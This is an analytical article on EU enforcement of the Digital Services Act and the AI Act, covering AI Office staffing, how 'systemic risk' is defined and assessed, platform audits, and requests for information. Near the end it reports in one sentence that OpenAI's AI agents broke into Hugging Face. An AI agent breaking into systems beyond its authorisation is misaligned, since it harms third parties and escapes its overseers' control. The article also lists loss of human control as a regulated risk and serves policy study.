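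Copying the DSA fee into the AI Act would let the Office's income rise with its workload, which the present arrangement does not do. But the DSA fee is capped according to profit, so it would exempt any AI company that still makes losses, however powerful its models, and leave companies such as Google and Amazon to pay its share. The AI Act also covers some very small providers, which lawmakers would presumably want to exempt.

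### How many would be enough

In his 2024 article, Voss called for more than 200 people in the AI compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He took the number from Virkkunen's promise of a 200-person DSA enforcement team by the same date. The Commission's accounts give yearly averages, so they don't show whether the DSA team reached 200 in December 2025. The two AI units were still far below 200 eight months later.

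The think tank Pour Demain recommended a lower target over a longer period, with at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare. In September 2026 eight think tanks repeated that figure in an open letter to the Commission, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Nobody knows how many people the job needs, because no authority has done it before. Voss's figure is best read as a demand for equal treatment with the DSA, and it covers the two units' work on AI systems as well as on models.

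The Commission has responded with new posts but has not adopted either target. In July 2026, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract posts in the two units during 2027. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 staff. The posts depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's next long-term budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

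At the end of July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was expanding by 38 people, the number of new staff in the Omnibus plan. Some of these may be the same posts as the 40. The Commission justified the 38 by the Office's new duties over AI systems, so they shouldn't all be counted as extra capacity for supervising models. Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn, when he said in a podcast that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like (quoted in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

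### Why hiring is slow

Job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Transformer quoted Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, as saying that this would be good pay in almost any other sector. But leading AI companies can pay technical staff more than a million dollars a year. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

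Applicants must be EU citizens, which excludes most of the world's AI researchers. The Commission is under political pressure to balance nationalities, but it has no quota and, contrary to what many people believe, does not have to balance them within each team. In a vacancy notice for DG CONNECT, the European Commission (2025) encouraged applicants from 15 under-represented member states, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but said it would choose on merit and reserve no posts.

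A contract agent in the AI Office starts on a one-year contract and can stay for at most six years. The Commission fined X two years after opening its first case against the company, and a court challenge can take several more. Someone hired at the start of such a case may have to leave before it ends. Digital Services Act enforcement has the same problem, since contract agents supplied two thirds of its fee-funded working time in 2025.

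The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, competes with the AI Office for technical experts. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It began with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cited by Transformer. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way, to the AI Office's safety unit, which also recruited Simon Möller from Google and Jan Brauner from Oxford. The institute has no AI law to enforce, so it needs fewer lawyers and can spend more of its money on testing.

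Senior posts in the AI Office stayed empty for a long time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit had no permanent head from the Office's reorganisation in June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had worked on digital policy for two decades. By then the duties on model providers had applied for more than four months.

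### The lead scientific adviser and outside experts

The post of lead scientific adviser took even longer to fill. The adviser guides the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, particularly their testing and evaluation, according to the advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025). MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked among its own officials. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that few officials would have the scientific standing for the job, and that without a respected scientist the Office would struggle to attract other specialists.

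The Commission then opened the post to outsiders, with a deadline in December 2024, but did not have an adviser until summer 2026. It chose Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control at Oxford. He studies systems whose behaviour is partly random, including autonomous ones, and how to establish that they will behave as they should, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His appointment met the critics' demand for an outside scientist, but by then the Office had spent the whole first year of the model duties without an adviser.

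Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced that the Commission had appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists in June 2026 for two-year terms. The Office also buys technical help. Its 2025 tender for AI safety assistance, worth about €9 million, covered risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, as well as software for testing AI agents. Contractors give the Office access to skills it can't recruit at its own salaries. However, Lawfare warned that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that some of these evaluators also work with the companies that make the models.

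The platform enforcers have relied on contractors from early on. In 2024 they spent €13.9 million of fee income on ten service contracts covering subjects such as election risks, app stores and the protection of minors. In 2025 they spent €3.5 million on nine contracts, and paid another €5 million to the EU's Intellectual Property Office for its expertise.

### What the two sides share

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is the resource that DSA enforcement teams and the AI Office are most likely to share, since the AI Office is also meant to work with it. Its scientists in the Joint Research Centre test the algorithms of platforms and search engines. DG CONNECT paid the centre €7 million from the supervisory fee in 2024 and €1 million in 2025. The accounts do not include a reason for the drop, which may reflect the timing of payments rather than a reduction in ECAT's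 work.

The Joint Research Centre also published several technical reports on general-purpose models in 2025, on subjects such as training compute and safety benchmarks, so it has worked for both DSA enforcement and the AI Office. It is harder to establish how much of ECAT's own time goes to the AI Office, because the AI Act doesn't require a yearly account like the one for the DSA fee.

The DSA enforcement teams and the AI Office appear to handle their cases with separate tools. For the DSA, DG CONNECT pays the Commission's competition department for computing capacity and case-management support, which cost €0.32 million in 2024 and €0.87 million in 2025. In November 2025 the AI Office's tools, including one for handling cases, were mostly still in development. Some may use existing Commission software, but the Commission described them as tools for the AI Act and planned to extend them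 to the Office's new duties. The two laws also have separate whistleblower channels.

The Commission does not publish figures on how many officials have moved between the platform teams and the AI Office. Its public directory names managers but few of the case handlers who would be most likely to move. The July 2026 recruitment notice does show which skills would transfer. A legal officer needs two or three years of experience in EU digital law, competition law or product safety, including hands-on compliance or investigation work, so a lawyer from the DSA team could qualify. The technical jobs are much further from platform work. They include protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

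The same notice promises recruits a place in mixed teams of lawyers and technical experts. It mentions joint investigations with member states, but no joint teams with the platform directorates. Its passage on how the AI Office will store applications does refer to people who want to work for "the Platforms directorate of DG CNECT", so whoever wrote the notice probably adapted an earlier one for DSA staff.

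In the financial statement for the Omnibus, the Commission also listed clear procedures for investigations and close cooperation with national authorities as lessons from DSA enforcement for the AI Act. After ChatGPT's designation, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommended that the DSA and AI Act teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix, according to Uuk's newsletter.

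## What counts as systemic risk and how it is assessed

To share a risk matrix, the DSA and AI Act teams would need a common meaning of "systemic risk", which the two laws don't provide. The term comes from finance, where it means the danger that one failure, such as a bank's collapse, sets off others until the whole system breaks down. The DSA and the AI Act apply it to harms like election interference and biological weapons, where the "system" is much less obvious.

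### The DSA's four groups of risk

Under Article 34 of the law that the European Parliament and Council adopted, very large services must assess any systemic risks in the EU that stem from their design, their functioning or the way people use them. The DSA has no definition of the term, only four groups of risk that every assessment must include:

- the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material;
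- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

Companies can add to the list of systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) found that Meta had created a category for deceptive and misleading behaviour. An open list can cover new harms without a change in the law. It also leaves a lot to negotiation between platforms and the Commission, a common criticism in the research that *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews.

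The meaning of "systemic risk" in finance is only of limited help in interpreting the DSA. EU Law Analysis concludes that the General Court, in its judgment on Amazon's designation, rejected one specific use of the analogy with finance but left room for a broader comparison between the two systems of supervision.

### The AI Act's definition and the compute threshold

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model is widely used or because it could harm fundamental rights, public security, health, safety, or "society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into products that other companies build on it.

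High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. This standard rises as models improve, so a model can in principle fall below it without becoming safer.

Under Article 51, a model comes under the heavier duties if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission judges equivalence by criteria that include the model's number of users, and an alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt its decision. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

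A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

This model falls just below the threshold. With twice as many parameters it would reach 1.8 × 10^25 and come under the presumption.

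The threshold is practical because a developer can do this sum before training begins, but it is a much poorer measure of danger. Hacker and colleagues note that a smaller model used throughout critical infrastructure could fall below the threshold, while a larger one that hardly anyone uses would exceed it. The threshold may also catch too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years.

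The hardest words to interpret in the definition are "specific to". Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. If the whole category of risk had to be new to the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Almost everything would qualify if the risk only had to involve something that advanced models can do, such as writing text. Hacker and colleagues would like a broad reading, but they conclude that the Act and the Commission's guidelines best support an intermediate one, which requires the level of risk to be significantly higher in the most advanced models. This excludes serious dangers that are about the same in old and new models. One of their examples is the use of fairly ordinary image models to produce fake nude pictures of real people.

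Scholars disagree about how much the DSA and the AI Act differ on systemic risk. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that there may be very little difference in practice. The AI Act's phrase "society as a whole" is nearly as open as the DSA's list, and its reference to the market may not narrow its scope much, because both laws rest on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA has the better concept because it doesn't limit systemic risk to market effects or to the most advanced services.

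Palumbo is persuasive about the interests that the DSA and the AI Act protect. But the AI Act still requires a systemic risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, a condition the DSA doesn't have. This condition could exclude many of the everyday harms that people associate with chatbots.

### How a platform assesses its risks

The DSA's method is a yearly cycle:

1. The company identifies and assesses the risks of its service, weighing how severe and how probable each one is. It has to consider five factors: recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising, and its use of data.
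2. Under Article 35 it adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It might redesign a feature, change what its algorithm recommends or label deepfakes.
3. Under Article 37 it pays an independent auditor to check its compliance with the DSA at least once a year. For each duty the auditor gives an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or justify why it won't.
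4. Under Article 42 it sends the results to the Commission and its national coordinator. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it also publishes the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report and its response to the auditor. It may remove confidential information.

In the first step, most platforms rate a risk before and after considering their safeguards. Pinterest rated the probability of illegal content as "possible" and its severity as "significant", according to Watolla. Together these ratings made the risk medium, and it fell to low once Pinterest considered its safeguards.

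A company must also assess any new function that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks before launching it. Albert (2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*) cites TikTok's withdrawal of a rewards programme from the EU as an example of what can happen when a platform overlooks this step. In January 2026 the Commission raised the same issue with X over Grok (PPC Land, *Systemic risk*).

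The public sees the risk assessments only after a delay. The first were due in August 2023, and the platforms published their first batch of reports in November 2024.

### How a model provider assesses its risks

Article 55 of the AI Act has little detail on how providers should carry out their duties. For the companies that sign it, the Code's safety and security chapter supplies a method:

1. The company writes a framework describing how it manages risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
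2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are always on the list: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
3. It analyses each risk. It works out scenarios in which harm could occur, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
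4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, it defines tiers in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It also allows a safety margin for errors in its tests.
5. If the risks are not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, restricting or withholding the model as necessary. It may go ahead only when it finds the risks acceptable.
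6. It sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. For its most capable models it updates the report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

For biological weapons, a company might define a low tier in which the model offers no more than a search engine does, a middle tier in which it helps a science graduate through steps that would otherwise fail, and a high tier in which it helps experts design something new. If tests put the model just below the middle tier, the safety margin might lead the company to apply the middle tier's safeguards anyway. Under the Code, the company defines these tiers itself but has to justify them.

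The Model Report must contain the evaluation results, a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of model inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has given the AI Office an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

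### The two methods side by side

| | DSA | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assesses | A service, with its algorithms, rules and users | A model, with its foreseeable uses in products |
| When | Yearly, and before launching a critical new function | During development, in full before release, and after important changes |
| Main evidence | Platform records, outside research and consultations | Model tests, risk scenarios, expert views and incident data |
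| Who checks | An independent auditor and the Commission | Outside evaluators, in most cases, and the AI Office |
| What the public sees | The assessment, the audit report and the company's response, with redactions | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce risk |

The DSA's yearly risk assessment covers platforms that are already running, so it usually leads to adjustments to the service. The DSA requires effective mitigation but does not set a level of remaining risk above which a service must stop. An AI model provider can still decide not to release a model, and the assessment method in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is built around that decision.

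A test can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it, but the testers have to guess how people will behave outside the laboratory. A platform's records cover real behaviour, but only what the platform noticed and decided to count.

The outside checks also differ, because a DSA auditor judges whether the company has met its legal duties, while an outside evaluator under the Code tests the model. A model provider can go without an outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. No outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a provider has followed the Code as a whole, so the AI Office has to judge that.

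A good reason to publish less about models is that a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous. That reason hardly applies to a company's general method of rating risks.

### An example: false stories in an election

Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good at persuasion. During a national election campaign, a group uses it to write thousands of false posts about a candidate's health, each adapted to its reader, and spreads them on a very large social network.

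Under the Code, the provider would have assessed this risk before releasing the model, because harmful manipulation is on the compulsory list. It might have asked volunteers to discuss a political question with the model, measured how far their views moved, and compared that shift with the shift among volunteers who had read material by professional campaigners. If the model moved opinions much more than the campaigners or the provider's older models did, the risk would be specific to its advanced capabilities. The provider could then train the model to refuse such requests, watch for accounts that produce political text in bulk, or limit who can use it. The AI Office would receive the test results in the Model Report.

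Under the DSA, the social network would assess the threat to elections and civic discourse. It would consider whether its recommender system would promote the posts because people react to them, whether the group could pay to target undecided voters, and whether the network has enough moderators who speak the country's language. It could then slow the spread of posts from suspicious accounts, label AI-generated material and add staff for the campaign. An auditor would check some of this later, and the public might read about it a year after the vote.

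The Code's method can identify the problem before anyone has written a post. It also helps with lies spread by e-mail or on small forums, which no DSA assessment covers. But if the group only wants many plausible lies, an older or smaller model will do, and that model may fall outside Article 55. The provider also can't see how far the posts spread after someone copies them out of its product.

The DSA's method covers the posts regardless of which model or person wrote them, and the network can measure their reach. But the method applies only to designated services, and the network may not detect the campaign until many people have seen it.

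Suppose instead that a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking an essential medicine. If the chatbot is part of a very large platform or search engine, the DSA assessment should cover the danger under public health. The danger fits the AI Act's definition less well. Hacker and colleagues cite an older comparison in which GPT-3.5 produced false information in 40% of cases and the more advanced GPT-4 in 29%. If better models make fewer such errors, it is hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced ones. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow counterargument, that better models make more convincing errors that people are more likely to act on.

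The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" (state false things as fact) as a possible source of systemic risk, so a provider must consider it. The provider could still conclude that bad medical advice isn't a systemic risk. If someone then dies, the provider must report the incident to the AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 15 days for serious harm to health. The Office might therefore learn of the danger only after someone had been hurt. For models inside very large services, recital 118 of the AI Act relies mainly on the DSA assessment.

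### What platforms have published

The first batch of reports covered 19 services. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) called them an important step towards transparency. Meta measured 122 risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*.

The reports are hard to compare. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of content moderation during an election, notes that platforms have no official guidance on method. Of the eight social media services it looked at, only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, reported risk in the same way. Watolla found that Google used no severity scale, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 and hate speech at tier 4, and lowered both to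 tier 2 after mitigation. Readers cannot tell whether Facebook's tier 2 is a higher or lower risk than Pinterest's "low".

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed three years of risk assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Each report runs to more than 100 pages. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) found that the later reports were better structured but had not meaningfully improved in content. The platforms didn't explain what level of risk they would accept or what measurements they based their ratings on. TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing which rights were most at risk.

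ECNL also compared the assessments with the platforms' own complaint figures. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 moderation decisions after 483,750 complaints (51%). TikTok restored about 1.3 million items after about 3 million complaints (43%), while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98% accurate.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict each other, because people complain mostly when they think the platform was wrong, and some removals may not have been automated. But a serious assessment of the risk to free expression would have discussed them, and ECNL found no such discussion. X, by contrast, inferred too much from its appeals data. It claimed about 99% accuracy for one type of label because only 1% of appeals had succeeded, although users had appealed against just 2% of the labels.

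Two other civil society groups, Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), studied how the November 2025 reports treated elections and public debate. Their *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) found that platforms still blamed "bad actors" for most risks and rarely examined their own recommender systems as a cause. On a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong", Meta, Google and LinkedIn scored no higher than "limited" on any of the four criteria.

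The scores are the judgement of campaigning organisations, but ECNL and Watolla, using different approaches, also found that the reports lacked detail and critical self-examination. All of these assessments were based on the public versions of the reports. The Commission receives the full versions and can demand the supporting documents, so its officials may know much more.

National coordinators and the Commission could have made the reports more consistent through the European Board for Digital Services, which must publish a yearly overview of the main risks and best practices. Watolla criticises the Board's first overview for listing mitigation measures without judging whether they work.

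### What auditors found, and what they avoided

The auditors rated the assessments much more favorably than civil society did. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. Albert's review of all 19 found that only one company, X, received negative opinions on its duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked its risks to safeguards. They seldom judged whether the platform had rated a risk correctly.

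Four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) received no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating them. An industry group that includes all three firms had advised auditors not to give an opinion in such cases, because the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. As a result, the companies whose compliance is most in doubt go without an independent check on these duties.

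X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice. It found gaps in how X had assessed the effects of its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data risks but couldn't produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) report in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that the share of positive audit opinions across all DSA duties rose from 72% to 79% between the first and second audits, while the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. They work for KPMG, which also audits platforms, and interpret the figures as a sign of better compliance.

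That may be partly right, but the second year also included four more services. The shares of positive, commented and negative opinions add up to 100% in both years, so they appear to leave out the duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If so, X's change of auditor could have improved the average without any improvement at X.

Other researchers have questioned the audits' methods. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first 19 reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that audits varied in method and in how deeply they examined AI-driven systems.

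### Whether the Code avoids the same problems

The Code addresses some of these weaknesses. ECNL found no thresholds for acceptable risk, whereas the Code requires measurable risk tiers and a written justification for going ahead. The AI Office also receives test results and samples instead of general assurances. Outside evaluators examine the model itself, which is more substantive than checking company procedures. The Code also partly provides for independent audits of models before release. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% of the experts surveyed, depending on the type of risk, agreed that such audits were effective.

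The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice doesn't make companies' risk ratings comparable. Each company writes its own tiers and may express a risk as a word such as "moderate", a matrix or a range of probabilities. The drafters chose not to set common indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. Two providers could therefore test similar models and reach ratings as hard to compare as those of Pinterest and Facebook.

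Fundamental rights are a weak point in both systems. ECNL found that platforms assessed only some of the rights they should have covered. The Code asks providers to consider fundamental rights, but of its four compulsory risks, only harmful manipulation touches on them. Hacker and colleagues regard this as a significant gap, especially for discrimination.

Outsiders will also find it much harder to judge how well model providers assess systemic risk. Civil society could criticise the platforms' ratings because the DSA made the platforms publish them, but nobody outside the AI Office and the model providers can routinely examine full Model Reports.

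The drafters were probably not responding to most of this criticism, because it came too late. They worked on the Code from autumn 2024 to July 2025. They could have read the first platform reports, published in November 2024, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's critique, published in May 2025. But Albert's review of the audits and the studies by ECNL, Liberties and EPD, and Watolla all appeared after the Code was complete.

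### Where the Code's method came from

The case that the DSA served as a template is strongest for the AI Act itself. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for AI models with systemic risk. Parliament and the Council agreed to add them in December 2023, when the DSA already required very large platforms to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" under the Commission's supervision. Palumbo treats the two sets of duties as one regulatory approach and cites official documents that call for consistent application. Those documents are evidence that the Commission wanted the laws to fit together, but they don't establish that one was copied from the other.

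There is less evidence about the Code. Its commitments, glossary and lists of risks don't mention the DSA, and neither does the chairs' statement, although the statement cites the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment.

The method looks much more like the safety frameworks that AI companies had already written. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied levels of dangerous capability to stronger safeguards. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The Code's tiers and its rule on whether to proceed follow the same logic, and it also uses the term "Framework" for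 the company's document.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. Companies could change their own frameworks as they liked, but signatories must justify their tiers to a regulator and report on each model.

Other parts of the chapter have different origins. It attributes its four compulsory risks partly to "international approaches", and refers to a report by the American research organisation RAND when discussing the protection of model weights. Its reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for the gravest incidents match those in Article 73 of the AI Act, part of the Act's product safety rules for high-risk systems. It separates the managers who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who provide assurance, which resembles the "three lines" model that banks and other large companies use.

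Harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as a possible threat to democratic processes and fundamental rights, is the risk that overlaps most with the DSA. Platforms have had to assess such risks since 2023, so the platform directorates have several years of reports that the AI Office could use to judge a provider's risk scenarios.

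## Requests for information

Platforms choose what to include in their risk assessments, as AI companies do with their Model Reports. When officials want more, they usually start with a request for information, a formal letter with questions and a deadline. Under both laws, the Commission can send one without opening proceedings.

### Two forms under the DSA

Article 67 of the DSA, as Prighter reproduces it, lets the Commission demand information "by simple request or by decision". In both cases the Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. The two methods differ in the consequences for a company that doesn't answer.

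A company can be fined for answering a simple request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not for ignoring it. If the Commission requests the information by decision, Article 74 also allows a fine for failing to reply. The maximum fine is 1% of annual income or worldwide turnover, and Article 76 adds periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €100 million, plus up to about €1.4 million a day. When the Commission issues a decision, it must tell the company that it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

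TikTok went through both stages within a week. In April 2024 it launched TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. TikTok missed the deadline, so the Commission opened proceedings and ordered it by decision to produce the document by the next day. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later.

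The Commission can also question other businesses and professionals who may know something about a suspected breach, including a platform's auditors.

### One form under the AI Act

In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, *Article 91* contains no such division. The Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it must already keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information needed to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider must then supply the information. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

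Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider, but the provider can't insist on one. The technical compliance dialogues can serve much the same purpose.

The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request, but it can't send one to a company itself. It must explain to the Commission why it needs the information for its work, and the access must be necessary and proportionate. Springlex (2025) reproduces the separate rules for the Panel's requests.

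Only providers have to answer a request under Article 91. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Office can make OpenAI answer questions about the break-in, but it has to rely on voluntary cooperation from Hugging Face and any outside firm that tested the agents. In a DSA case, enforcers could demand information from businesses in that position.

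### Where the word "simple" came from

Article 91 of the AI Act provides for only one kind of request for information, but the AI Office headed its first letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, which represents model providers in the EU, and so had a first-hand view.

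The distinction between a "simple request" and a decision comes from competition law. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, the Commission first had to ask a company for information, and could issue a binding decision only if the company failed to reply in time or left something out. Regulation 1/2003, which replaced it, lets the Commission use either from the start. Article 67 of the DSA follows that model closely.

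The law firm Orrick (2024) also drew on competition law to explain the AI Act's investigative powers, describing it as the only field in which the Commission had used such powers before. By then, however, the Commission had been sending DSA requests for six months.

The wording suggests that the AI Act's provision on information requests is based on the DSA rather than on Regulation 1/2003, the competition regulation. In Regulation 1/2003, the sentence on simple requests mentions penalties for "incorrect or misleading" information, while the DSA and the AI Act both add "incomplete". Apart from the word "simple", the list of what a letter must contain is almost the same in Article 91(4) of the AI Act as in Article 67(2) of the DSA. The drafters of the AI Act seem to have used the DSA's paragraph on simple requests and dropped the next one, on decisions. Whoever wrote the heading in August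 2026 may also have started from a DSA letter, as would be natural inside DG CONNECT, but a competition template would have produced the same words.

A model provider can be fined for not replying to a request, but the word "simple" in the heading could also lead a lawyer used to the DSA to think that a reply is voluntary. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. The AI Act doesn't require a second request, but the Commission may intend to send one anyway, which would bring back something like the two stages of 1962.

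It is unsettled whether an AI company can challenge every request for information under Article 91 in court. In competition law, a company can challenge a decision requiring information but not a simple request, because a simple request doesn't oblige it to do anything. An AI company could argue that every Article 91 request is in substance a decision, whatever it is called, because ignoring it can lead to a fine.

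### What a bad answer can cost

In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, Article 101 sets a single maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and expressly covers providers that ignore a request for information or answer it badly. Some commentary gives the wrong maximum for these failures; Lawfare put it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which applies them to companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

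| Failure | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| No answer to a simple request | No fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| No answer to a decision | Up to 1% of income or turnover, plus daily penalties | No such decision under Article 91 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer | Up to 1% of income or turnover | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

For a start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million, 3% of turnover is €600,000, so the AI Act's higher ceiling of €15 million applies, which is three quarters of its turnover. The DSA's 1% ceiling would be €200,000. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate and show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a start-up that misses a deadline is very unlikely to pay close to the maximum.

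The AI Office lacks the DSA's daily penalty. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but it gives the Commission no power to impose one on a model provider. The phrase appears to be left over from another law. A provider that delays therefore risks a single fine at the end, whereas a platform that delays after a decision can face a penalty that grows every day.

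### What the Commission has asked platforms

The number of DSA requests the Commission has sent is hard to determine. The Commission announces many of them in press releases but doesn't normally publish the letters or the replies. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), which examines the case of X, describes DSA enforcement as substantially opaque because few of the legal documents are public. Two rounds of letters in early 2024 included 25 requests, so the total is certainly much higher than the number of formal proceedings.

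The Commission sent its first requests to X, Meta and TikTok in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, and asked mainly about illegal content and disinformation. Later requests often concerned the protection of minors or illegal products on marketplaces. The Commission has also asked about advertising, recommender systems and financial scams.

A request can quickly lead to a case. The Commission questioned the marketplace Temu about illegal products on 11 October 2024 and opened proceedings 20 days later. A request can also resolve a concern without a case. In March 2024 the Commission asked LinkedIn whether advertisers could target people using sensitive personal data, such as their political opinions. In June LinkedIn said it would stop letting advertisers in Europe target people by LinkedIn group membership, the feature at issue.

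### The 2024 requests about generative AI

On 14 March 2024 the Commission sent questions about generative AI to eight services: Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X. It asked how they were reducing the risks of false chatbot answers, deepfakes that spread widely and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Because the European Parliament elections were less than three months away, the companies had to answer the election questions by 5 April. They had until 26 April to answer the rest, which covered illegal content, fundamental rights, gender-based violence, minors and mental well-being.

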